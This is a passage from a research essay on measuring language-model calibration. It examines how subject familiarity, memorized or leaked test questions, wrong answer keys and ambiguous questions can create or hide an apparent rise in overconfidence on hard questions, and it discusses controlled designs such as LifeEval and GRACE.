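Studies of models' internal activity suggest why a familiar subject can by itself raise a model's confidence. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to familiar names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. When the researchers strengthened the signal for unfamiliar names, a small chat model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar people, places and works, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the signal for familiar names made it invent facts about a player who does not exist.

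Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer, but a signal for known names switches this default off. This can happen even when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then makes up an answer. For example, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about a less prominent researcher, it replied that it could not name a paper.

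The two studies show how recognition can lead to an unjustified answer, but because neither measured confidence as a number, they don't show how much recognition adds to a calibration gap.

Recognizing a name is also much easier for a model than knowing facts about the person. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Even in the smallest model, internal activity before the first word of the answer separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. But from smallest to largest, the models got all five sampled answers right for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the famous athletes. The marking was strict and failed some answers only because they were cut off. More lenient marking raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33, which still left the largest model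 unreliable on nine of the 42. In 2,520 answers about all three kinds of athlete, the models refused twice and hedged once.

### Memorized test questions

A model can also be familiar with a whole test question. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for finding exact strings in internet-scale text, traces several ways this happens. AIME problems are on public websites, other quizzes copy GSM8K questions, and papers quote GPQA questions as examples. Most of the leaked questions it found came with their answers.

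The effect of memorization on a calibration study depends on how difficulty is measured. If the measure comes from other models trained on the same leaked problems, a memorized olympiad problem will be classed as easy. If it comes from human solve rates, the problem stays in the hard group but raises the tested model's accuracy there. Suppose the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is +0.25 on new hard questions. If a fifth of the hard group is memorized, and the model answers those questions with 90% confidence and gets them all right, the gap on them is −0.10 and the gap for the whole group is only +0.18.

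Memorized questions can still be hard. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on multiple-choice questions they had memorized than on others. The models may have learned the text of these questions without learning to solve them, or the questions may have been harder to begin with. Either way, researchers should not assume that a leaked question has a small gap.

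### How to measure familiarity

Page views and counts of language editions are free and require no access to the model. But they reflect current interest in a subject, which is only loosely related to how often it appeared in the training text. Abdallah and colleagues compared page views with signs of familiarity inside their 22 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.70. Page views also measure interest in a whole subject rather than a particular fact, so a question about Messi's primary school would count as familiar.

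Counting how often the subject and the answer appear together in an open collection of text is a closer measure of a model's familiarity with a fact. But the developers of the strongest models don't publish their training data, so the count has to come from some other collection. A search for exact words also merges people who share a name and misses paraphrases. For obscure facts, the counts may be too small to be useful. The player and the birthplace appeared together in a median of three Wikipedia articles for the basketball questions that ChatGPT answered correctly, and one for those it got wrong.

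Some researchers use the probability that a model gives to a name. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports these averages for Llama 3.3 70B on statements about the locations of cities:

| Kind of statement | Average probability of the name |
|---|---|
| True | 0.248 |
| False | 0.240 |
| About fictional places | 0.182 |
| With made-up names | 0.021 |

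As a measure of familiarity should, the measure separates names the model has encountered from names it has not, but hardly separates true statements from false ones. However, many studies compute confidence from the same kind of probability, so sorting questions by this measure may partly sort them by confidence. Ferrando and colleagues' labels have a related problem, because they count a name as known if the model gets at least two facts about it right, which makes familiarity depend on accuracy. This was fine for finding internal signals, but a calibration study would need to label names using facts separate from the questions it scores.

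A model cannot have memorized a question written after its training data ended. The publication date is therefore the best protection against leaks, provided that the developer states the cutoff correctly and the question is not adapted from an older one. But the date is a poor guide to how familiar the subject is. A new exam question on falling bodies is about as familiar as an old one, while a trivial question about last week's election may be completely unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues checked their signals on 283 songs released after their models' cutoff, and even some of those titles may have appeared in older text.

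Contamination tests look for traces of a benchmark in the training text, usually by searching for long runs of matching words. The developers of GPT-3 used runs of 13 words, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). A question such as "Who directed *Casablanca*?" is too short to match. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that even if developers delete every exact copy, the training text may still contain paraphrases, discussions and parts of solutions that point to the answer.

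Different contamination tests can give very different results. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for 513 questions from MMLU and found 13.8% of them. The highest rate was 66.7%, in philosophy, which probably means six out of nine questions, since the sample averages nine per subject. A second test on the same questions checked whether six models could fill in missing parts and flagged 72.5% on average. Some of these are probably false alarms, because a model can often guess a missing answer option from the others.

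The last method is to reword the question, on the assumption that a model which only memorized the text will then fail. In the same study, accuracy on 100 questions fell by an average of 7.0 points when the rewording referred to things indirectly, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. But the model first has to work out what an indirect reference refers to, which could lower accuracy even on questions it has never seen. Researchers can check this by rewording some newly written questions in the same way. If accuracy falls by 7 points on those too, the drop is not evidence of memorization. Researchers should also leave the request for a confidence score unchanged, because *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the wording of that request can change a model's stated confidence, especially in smaller models.

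### How an uneven mix creates or hides degradation

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on familiar questions and has a gap of +0.20 on unfamiliar ones, whatever their difficulty. The easy group is 90% familiar and the hard group 30%:

| Group | Gap on familiar questions | Gap on unfamiliar questions | Share familiar | Gap for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | +0.20 | 90% | +0.02 |
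| Hard | 0 | +0.20 | 30% | +0.14 |

The gap appears to rise by 0.12, but difficulty has no effect on it. The hard group just contains more unfamiliar questions.

An uneven mix can also hide a real effect. Now suppose that recognition makes a model too confident on familiar questions and that it is too cautious on easy unfamiliar ones. The gap rises by 0.20 with difficulty on both kinds of question, but the easy group is 90% familiar and the hard group 10%:

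| Group | Gap on familiar questions | Gap on unfamiliar questions | Share familiar | Gap for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.05 | −0.15 | 90% | +0.03 |
| Hard | +0.25 | +0.05 | 10% | +0.07 |

The totals rise by only 0.04, and most studies would be too small to detect that. If the difference between the familiar and unfamiliar gaps is the same in both groups, as it is here, the rise in the totals is

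rise at equal familiarity + (share familiar in hard − share familiar in easy) × (familiar gap − unfamiliar gap)

In the first example this is 0 + (−0.6) × (−0.20) = 0.12, and in the second it is 0.20 + (−0.8) × 0.20 = 0.04. Hard questions are usually less familiar. When the model is more overconfident on unfamiliar questions, this difference in familiarity makes calibration appear to degrade with difficulty even if it doesn't, as in the recommendation study. When the model is more overconfident on familiar questions, which the misfiring signals for known names could cause, the difference hides real degradation.

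Researchers can tell which case they have by reporting the gap separately for familiar and unfamiliar questions in each difficulty group. They can then weight both groups to the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Both steps require enough questions of each kind. If the hard group in the second example has 100 questions, only ten are familiar, and the standard error of the accuracy on those ten is about 0.15.

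Adjusting for familiarity also works much less well when the measure of familiarity is poor. Suppose a measure labels 80% of the questions in the first example correctly. Some questions labeled familiar are actually unfamiliar, and the hard group has more of these. The gap still rises by 0.07 among questions labeled familiar and by 0.12 among those labeled unfamiliar. Weighting the two labels equally leaves a rise of 0.09, so the adjustment removes only about a fifth of the false degradation.

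### When to adjust for familiarity

One objection to adjusting for familiarity is that unfamiliarity is part of what makes a question difficult. In factual recall it may be the main part, since little else makes an unknown footballer's birthplace harder to recall than Messi's. If so, the adjustment removes most of the difficulty that researchers set out to study. A model that is badly overconfident about obscure facts could then appear to be as well calibrated on hard questions as on easy ones. The adjusted result would be correct, but it would show only whether the gap between confidence and accuracy grows with difficulty among equally familiar facts.

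Researchers should adjust for familiarity if they claim that another part of difficulty, such as the number of steps, causes the overconfidence, or if they want to apply the result to a set with a different mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. An engineer's questions might be hard but familiar, such as long calculations about standard steel beams. In the first example, the model would be well calibrated on these questions, even though the hard group as a whole has a gap of +0.14.

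Researchers should not adjust for familiarity if they only want to know how far users can trust the model on their harder questions. If those questions are mostly about obscure subjects, the resulting overconfidence is a risk to users, whatever its cause. The unadjusted gap is then the right figure, as long as the test has about the same mix of familiar and obscure subjects as users' questions.

Researchers should remove leaked test questions or report them separately, whether or not they adjust for familiarity with the subject, because users hardly ever ask a question whose exact text and answer the model has memorized.

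For questions whose answers nobody can yet check, the most relevant figure is often the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on questions about familiar subjects whose answers were not in its training data. A model may have been trained on thousands of papers about Alzheimer's disease, but none of them contains an established answer to a question that is still open. Researchers could estimate how overconfident the model might be on such questions by testing it on findings published after its training data ended, in subjects the data covered well.

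## Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

A model can also score badly on a question because the answer key is wrong, or because the question doesn't contain enough information to determine a single answer. If flawed questions are more common in the hard group, calibration can appear to worsen with difficulty even if it doesn't.

### How a wrong key passes for difficulty

Cui looked for features that make the school word problems in GSM8K hard for models. The difficulties came from a Rasch fit to the answers of 5,000 models. One language model compared hard problems with easy ones and proposed explanations, and another judged which problems fitted each explanation. The feature with the largest effect was a mistake in the test itself:

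| Feature | Share of problems | Added difficulty (IRT units) |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer contains an error or contradiction | 1% | 3.7 |
| The solver must work out a rate, ratio or percentage | 9% | 2.0 |
| Intermediate results feed later calculations | 51% | 1.5 |
| The solver must set up an equation | 4% | 1.4 |

A model with a 90% chance of solving an ordinary problem would have only an 18% chance on one that is 3.7 units harder. The 95% interval for this effect runs from 3.0 to 4.4, but judging by the percentages, the test set had about 200 problems, only two of which had a flawed answer. A model, not a person, decided which answers were flawed. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but we should expect a large effect when thousands of models solve a problem correctly and get no credit.

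Here is how such questions can distort a calibration study. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in both difficulty groups and always states 90% confidence. The keys are wrong for 2% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. If a wrong answer almost never happens to match a wrong key, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − share of wrong keys)

| Group | True accuracy | Wrong keys | Measured accuracy | Confidence | Measured gap |
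|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 2% | 0.88 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Hard | 0.90 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.90 | +0.18 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, but the study reports that its gap grows by 0.16.

This can happen even when a test has few errors. Suppose 56 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and researchers sort the questions by how often other models solve them. Those models also lose credit on the 56 questions, so most of these end up in the hard group. If 40 of them are among the hardest 200 questions and 16 are among the other 800, the groups have the error rates in the table. Sorting by a measure that doesn't use the key, such as expert ratings, would spread the wrong keys more evenly. If each group had 5.6% wrong keys, both gaps would be 0.05 and there would be no false trend. However, experts make more mistakes when they write keys for difficult questions, so even a measure that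 doesn't use the key may leave more errors in the hard group.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this concentration in a test of image recognition. People had relabeled all 50,000 images, and 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, the share was 61%. The relationship is simple:

wrong labels after filtering = wrong labels before × (share of mislabeled images that pass ÷ share of all images that pass)

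The filter passed 3.8% of all images but about 21% of the mislabeled ones. Since 11.1% of all images were mislabeled, about 61% of the images that passed were mislabeled (0.111 × 0.21 / 0.038 ≈ 0.61). Only 11% of the images that passed were the kind such a filter is supposed to find, which are correctly labeled images of a single object that no classifier recognized.

The same formula shows how the share of wrong answer keys could rise in a text benchmark that keeps only questions that models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) did. About 19% of the attempted questions passed HLE's filter. If 4% of all submissions had wrong keys and 90% of those passed, the share of wrong keys among the questions that passed would be 0.04 × 0.9 / 0.19, or 19%. Careful human selection after the filter can prevent this. For ImageNet-A, people picked clear pictures of single objects from images that a classifier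 got wrong, and Guo found wrong labels on only about 10% of a sample.

### Error rates in current benchmarks

Audits of HLE have found error rates about as high as that. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis of published papers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse concluded about 29% had wrong or misleading answers. FutureHouse then released a smaller, checked set of questions. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's creators, later checked a health-focused subset and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. The estimates differ partly because the audits used different rules for what counts as an error. A published paper that contradicts the answer key is evidence against the key,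 but the paper itself may be wrong.

Older and easier tests have fewer errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU contain errors. The estimate comes from MMLU-Redux, in which people rechecked a sample of questions from every subject. *Jais 3* also notes that wrong keys limit the best achievable score on an Arabic version of MMLU to about 96%. Translated tests are especially prone to wrong keys because a translation can change which answer is correct.

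*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed repair of HLE. Outside experts reviewed each question, several models tried to solve it eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143. The other 689 remain uncertain, because resolving them would take rarer expertise or an assumption that the question doesn't state. One repaired question was about a method in which a small model drafts text and a large model accepts or rejects each word. Solvers had to say how often the large model accepts the draft when both models are the same. In theory the answer is "always", but the answer in the key was "less than always", on the grounds that different computing routines can produce slightly different numbers.

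Zhai and colleagues ran the same models on the text questions before and after the repairs. The "repaired questions" here are those whose wording or answer changed:

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, repaired questions | Calibration error, repaired questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
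| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 |

Calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, as we would expect if the models' confidence hardly changed and only the marking improved. Average confidence did rise on questions whose faulty wording was repaired, but by only 2 to 11 points. Wrong keys and bad wording therefore account for roughly 8 to 10 points of each model's calibration error on HLE. Most of the error remains, although the corrected set still includes the uncertain questions.

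Most of these models also did better on the repaired questions than on the test as a whole. One explanation is that many of these questions were never especially hard and passed the original filter only because their answer keys were wrong. Another is that models proposed some of the repairs, which could have made the new answers easier for similar models to match.

Flawed keys can't explain the extreme overconfidence of the earliest models on HLE. GPT-4o scored 2.7% with an average confidence of at least 82%. Even if 29% of all the keys were wrong and GPT-4o had answered every affected question correctly, its true accuracy would have been only about 32%.

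### When people disagree about the answer

People who fully understand a question sometimes choose different answers. Researchers usually take the majority's choice as the answer key. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues that this practice makes ordinary calibration measures misleading.

"Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree" (Baan et al., 2022) used about 1,500 pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It considered a hypothetical classifier that gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it, such as 0.60 for "follows" if 60% chose "follows". This classifier's top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25.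 RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers trained for this task, had an accuracy of only 74% but an ECE of 0.14, so it counts as better calibrated than the classifier that reproduces human judgments exactly.

Whether the imagined classifier is miscalibrated depends on what its probabilities mean and how researchers make the answer key. The probabilities are exactly right as estimates of the share of people who would choose each label, but too low as estimates of the chance that its answer matches the majority, because its answer always does. If researchers instead took each label in the key from one randomly chosen person, the classifier would match the key about 75% of the time and its ECE would be close to zero.

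Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model with the full set of votes:

- The distribution error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. If people split 60–30–10 and the model gives 80–15–5, the error is (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.20.
- The entropy error compares how undecided the model is with how divided people are.
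- The ranking score is the share of questions on which the model puts the options in the same order as people do.

These measures can lead to different conclusions from ECE. A standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced its average distribution error only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction made average confidence match average accuracy, but it did not help the model identify which questions divide people. All three measures need many votes per question, which few benchmarks have.

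Disagreement can also create a false trend with difficulty. Suppose researchers call questions easy if 95% of people agree on the answer and hard if only 60% do. The imagined classifier's gap is −0.05 on the easy questions and −0.40 on the hard ones, so it seems to become badly underconfident as questions get harder. If a real model is overconfident near the limit of its ability, this apparent underconfidence could cancel out its overconfidence.

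This is mainly a conceptual result, tested on an older classifier with three fixed labels. Later work suggests that similar problems affect language models that write free answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that measures based on disagreement between samples or models are guaranteed to track what a model doesn't know only if the question leaves no room for different answers. In the paper's own tests, uncertain answers were much more likely to be wrong than certain ones when the question was clear, but only slightly more likely when it was ambiguous. Even ordinary quiz questions can be ambiguous. A model labeled about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a popular trivia dataset, as not specific enough.

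### Several right answers and missing details

A question can lack a single right answer for two reasons, which push the calibration gap in opposite directions. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" is clear but has two right answers. "When was that building constructed?" can't be answered without knowing which building is meant. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions to compare these cases. Each set has a well-posed question with one answer, a question that accepts any of several answers, and a version of the well-posed question with a necessary detail removed. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked and often rewrote them.

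The researchers tested 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models. They scored each method by discarding the least certain answers first and seeing how quickly the remaining answers became more accurate. On this scale, 1 means the best possible order and 0 means a random one. The scores below are averages over the five models:

| Method | Well-posed questions | Questions with several right answers | Well-posed and underspecified questions mixed |
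|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density (similarity and probability of sampled answers) | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Confidence stated as a number | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when questions had several right answers or were missing a detail. When a question has several right answers, the model divides its probability among them and its samples differ, so uncertainty is high even when every answer is right. When a detail is missing, the model often picks one interpretation and repeats it, so uncertainty is lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

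The five models almost never asked for the missing detail. The highest rate was 3.5%, and GPT-4.1 never asked. But the prompt told them to give only a short answer, which surely discouraged questions. None of them was a reasoning model, so newer models may behave differently.

These scores measure how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones, not calibration. Halving every confidence value would leave them unchanged but could create a large calibration gap. Two examples show which way the gap would move. If a model gives each faction in the Civil War a probability of 0.5, it is always right with 50% confidence, so its gap is −0.50. If it answers the question about the building with 70% confidence and the key accepts only a request for clarification, its gap is +0.70.

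Many tests keep the original answer as the key even when the question's wording no longer determines it, and the resulting errors look just like errors on hard questions. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite clear medical exam questions as vague ones, for instance by leaving out clinical details. Accuracy fell for all the models they tested, although the questions covered the same medical knowledge.

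A mixture of clear and loose questions can hide real overconfidence. Suppose the hard group contains equal numbers of well-posed questions and questions with several right answers, and the key accepts all of them:

| Hard questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-posed | 0.65 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| Several right answers | 0.65 | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| Whole group | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

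The group looks perfectly calibrated, like the earlier mix of questions about federal and state law. If the key lists only one of the right answers to each question in the second row, and the model gives the listed answer in half of the cases where it is right, measured accuracy in that row falls to about 0.43 and the gap becomes +0.22. The whole group's gap is then +0.21, although the model's answers haven't changed.

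### Finding flawed questions

The most reliable check starts with a random sample of questions from each difficulty group, regardless of how any model answered. Two people who know the subject should solve each question separately, without seeing the key or a model's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. One person is not enough, because a single annotator can miss many errors. When one annotator labeled part of an image benchmark, Guo found errors in 41% of the labels but estimated the true rate at 57%, so the annotator had missed nearly three in ten of the errors. Two people who each missed errors at that rate independently would both miss only about 8% of them.

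Annotators should write out every reasonable reading of each question. "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" has different answers in the United States, Canada and Australia. If one reading is clearly intended, the question can stay. Otherwise, researchers should add the missing detail or put the question in a separate ambiguous group. They should list all acceptable answers for each reading they keep. Some ambiguity doesn't affect marking. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could be judged by highest occupied floor or highest tip, but both readings may lead to the same building.

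Models can detect some ambiguous questions, but not reliably. Nahum and colleagues had a model write out the possible readings of a question without answering it, then measured how many distinct readings there were. Their best version had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for methods that also generate answers and 0.5 for guessing.

A model's conflicting answers can help show whether a question is ambiguous or the model lacks knowledge. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, sampled ten answers to each question and asked a second model why they differed. For example, answers about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 were split between Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen, because the office changed hands that July. Researchers can test the second model's explanation by adding the missing detail, in this case the month,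 and sampling again. In this study, the answers became much more consistent on questions that the second model had labeled ambiguous, but stayed scattered where it had attributed the disagreement to missing knowledge. The method can't reveal an ambiguity when a model interprets the question the same way every time, because the ambiguity then causes no disagreement.

Wrong keys often leave a distinctive pattern in the results of many models. On a hard question with a correct key, stronger models do better. On one with a wrong key, stronger models may match the key *less* often than weak ones. Ordinary IRT models have no good way to represent this and tend to record it as high difficulty or low discrimination. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, added a fourth parameter d, the success rate that an extremely strong model would reach:

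P(right answer) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

One study used item response theory (IRT) to look for wrong answer keys, with data from 114 models on about 21,000 questions. In its model, d is the probability that the strongest models match the key. For each question, the study compared how well the data fit with d = 1, as on a sound question, and with d = 0. Of the 200 questions that most favored d = 0, 95% had wrong labels. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key reached 91.5%, so researchers without IRT software can use that count with little loss of accuracy. But the "true" labels in this test came from GPT-5.4 and other strong models. If strong models share a misconception, the method will flag a correct key, and the check may wrongly confirm that the key is an error.

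Automated checks also miss many errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a set of scanned documents and found that a common method, which flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns low probability, caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. The labeling mistakes followed a consistent pattern, so the classifier had learned them. The human review took seven annotators about two years.

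### Why researchers should also check the answers marked right

To save time, researchers often recheck only the questions that models got wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, checked the answer key only for questions on which at most one model was marked right, and found two errors. For GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8K, researchers likewise inspected the problems on which at least one strong model disagreed with the key. *Jais 3* acknowledges that its audit can't detect flaws in questions where every model's answer matches the key.

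Checking only the answer keys that a model disagrees with finds errors efficiently, but it overstates the model's accuracy, which makes an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is. The check restores credit the model lost through wrong keys but never removes credit it gained through them. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 hard multiple-choice questions, 100 of which have wrong keys. It answers 700 correctly, including 70 of those with wrong keys. On the other 30 questions with wrong keys, it picks the option marked correct in the key 15 times and gets credit for it. Those 15 are never checked, so the model's measured accuracy is 71.5% instead of 70%, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 8.5 percentage points instead of 10.

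| What researchers check | Answers counted as right | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 645 | +0.155 |
| Only answers marked wrong | 715 | +0.085 |
| Only answers marked wrong, with 30 real errors excused | 745 | +0.055 |
| All answers | 700 | +0.100 |

The third row probably describes the greater danger. Reviewers may decide that a confident, well-argued answer marked wrong is defensible, but nobody reviews the answers marked right with the same doubt. Hard groups have more answers marked wrong, so reviewers have more chances to accept wrong answers there. Checking only the answers marked wrong can therefore remove real calibration degradation as well as false degradation.

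Researchers who can't check everything can review all the confident answers marked wrong and a random sample of those marked right, then scale up the sample's results. In the example, about 2.3% of the 645 answers marked right should have been marked wrong. A sample of 100 would contain two or three of them, which is enough to show that the correction matters but not to measure it precisely.

Most audits check too few answers to estimate an answer key's overall error rate. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), two methods that let researchers stop at any point needed about 1,400 to 1,500 checks to estimate an error rate of 8.1% to within 2 percentage points. A random sample of fixed size would need about 740. Many difficulty groups contain only a few hundred questions, so checking every answer in the hard group may be simplest. Researchers should then report the gap under both the original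 and corrected keys, and separate out the questions that the experts couldn't resolve. In HLE, 28% of the questions are unresolved, so counting them all as right or all as wrong could change measured accuracy by up to 28 percentage points.

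## Varying difficulty while holding the kind of question fixed

When researchers sort existing questions by difficulty, the hard group often has more unfamiliar subjects, ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys than the easy one. Researchers can avoid much of this by varying the difficulty of one kind of question themselves. If nothing else changes, any change in the calibration gap must be due to the manipulation.

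Michael and colleagues compared different kinds of questions and also varied difficulty within one kind. On existing tests, GPT-4o was 5 points underconfident on science trivia and 50 points overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. The logic puzzles are harder, but they also have five options instead of four, start from a list of rules and need no scientific knowledge, and any of these differences could affect confidence. For LifeEval, their own test, they changed only a few details in a single question.

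### Predicting an age at death

LifeEval asks a model to guess a person's age at death and to give the probability that the guess is within a stated margin of the true age. Narrowing that margin from 20 years to 1 makes the question much harder but leaves its subject, format and length almost the same.

The researchers computed the chance that each guess was right from US life tables, which list the probability qᵢ that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Someone now aged a reaches age i with probability

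Sᵢ = (1 − q_a) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

so a guess of k is within r years of the truth with probability

Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for all ages i from k − r to k + r

Suppose the death rates are 30% at age 98, 32% at 99 and 35% at 100. A guess that a 98-year-old will die at 99 then has a 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.32 + 0.70 × 0.68 × 0.35 = 69% chance of being within a year. The same guess for a newborn would almost always be wrong.

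Difficulty is one minus the chance that the best possible guess is right. Averaged over all questions, that chance was 56.8%. Guesses from the five models the study classes as reasoning models had a 54.2% chance of being right, and guesses from the six chat models had a 52.8% chance. The guesses were therefore nearly as good as possible, so any large calibration gap had to come from the stated confidence.

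| Margin allowed | Mean confidence | True chance of success | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

The true chance differs by 82 points between these rows, but the models' confidence differs in the same direction by only 46 points.

Michael and colleagues summarized this for each model with the slope of the gap on difficulty. If a model makes the best possible guess on a question of difficulty D, its chance of success is 1 − D. If it always states the same confidence c, then

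gap = c − (1 − D) = D + (c − 1)

The gap then rises by one point for every point of difficulty, a slope of 1. If confidence falls exactly as fast as the chance of success, the slope is 0.

| Model | Mean confidence | Mean chance of success | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 |
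| Average of six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.732 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.168 |

Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely fell as the questions got harder. GPT-4o had a gap of only 5 points over the whole test, but its slope shows that it was overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and these errors mostly cancelled out.

The labels "reasoning" and "chat" are imprecise. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study classes as a chat model, got 97% of the law school puzzles right, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which it classes as reasoning models, got 42% and 45%. The two Claude models may have answered without extended reasoning. If we regroup the models by their results on these puzzles, the average slope is 0.13 for the four strong models and 0.67 for the other seven, so the difference in slope remains.

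### What could explain the slope

LifeEval computes accuracy instead of sampling it, so the slope can't come from the chance error that can make even a perfectly calibrated judge show a hard-easy effect.

Two other artifacts are possible but too small to explain the result. Models often round their confidence to the nearest 5%, but this changes it by at most 2.5 percentage points. Confidence also can't go below zero, so random errors in it would raise the average on very hard questions, but they would have to be very large to raise it from 9.6% to 34.2%. The models' failure to adjust their confidence enough is a much better explanation.

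DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the two lowest slopes, but their good results may partly reflect memorized values from the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the reasoning in every answer, and it found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from these two models. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 rarely used such values, and its slope was 0.18 with or without the suspicious answers. For OpenAI's o3, removing the suspicious answers raised the slope from 0.19 to 0.41, but left only 36 answers.

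The main limit of LifeEval is the kind of difficulty it tests. A guess about a lifespan usually fails because nobody can know when a particular person will die, not because the model lacks a fact or makes a mistake in a long argument. Each question also includes a number that shows how hard it is. A difficult proof comes with no such number, so the model has to detect that its own reasoning may have gone wrong. A high slope on LifeEval is thus strong evidence of a problem, since the model has missed an obvious signal, but a low slope doesn't show that the model will be well calibrated on proofs. LifeEval also covers only one subject, and it tested models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may have much lower slopes.

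### Quiz questions that get easier clue by clue

*GRACE* varies difficulty by revealing each of its 243 quiz questions clue by clue, from obscure to easy. All the clues in a question point to the same answer. In live matches, 17 human teams and three language models competed to interrupt the question and answer first. Interrupting too early risks a wrong answer, so a team's timing shows how confident it is.

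GPT-4 and GPT-4o got fewer than half of the answers right until they had seen at least 90% of the clues, and they buzzed with wrong answers much more often than the human teams. In a separate test without a live opponent, people who had the right answer buzzed more than half the time on most questions, while the models buzzed less than 45% of the time. As more clues appeared, people with a right answer became more likely to buzz and models became less likely to.

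The way the questions were written produced some of this overconfidence, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that models are overconfident when questions are hard. The writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses and revised their clues until it failed on all but the last sentence or two. The instructions encouraged early clues that drew *confident* wrong guesses. This built in early overconfidence for GPT-3.5, and probably to some extent for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may share its errors.

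Adding clues also makes the text longer and changes the kind of information it contains. Models did best when clues named things closely tied to the answer, such as a protein or a neighborhood, and worst on descriptions without names. If late clues contain more names, familiarity rises as the questions get easier. Each sentence in GRACE identifies the answer by itself, so researchers could keep the length roughly equal by showing a single early or late sentence. They could also pair early and late sentences that both contain names or both lack them.

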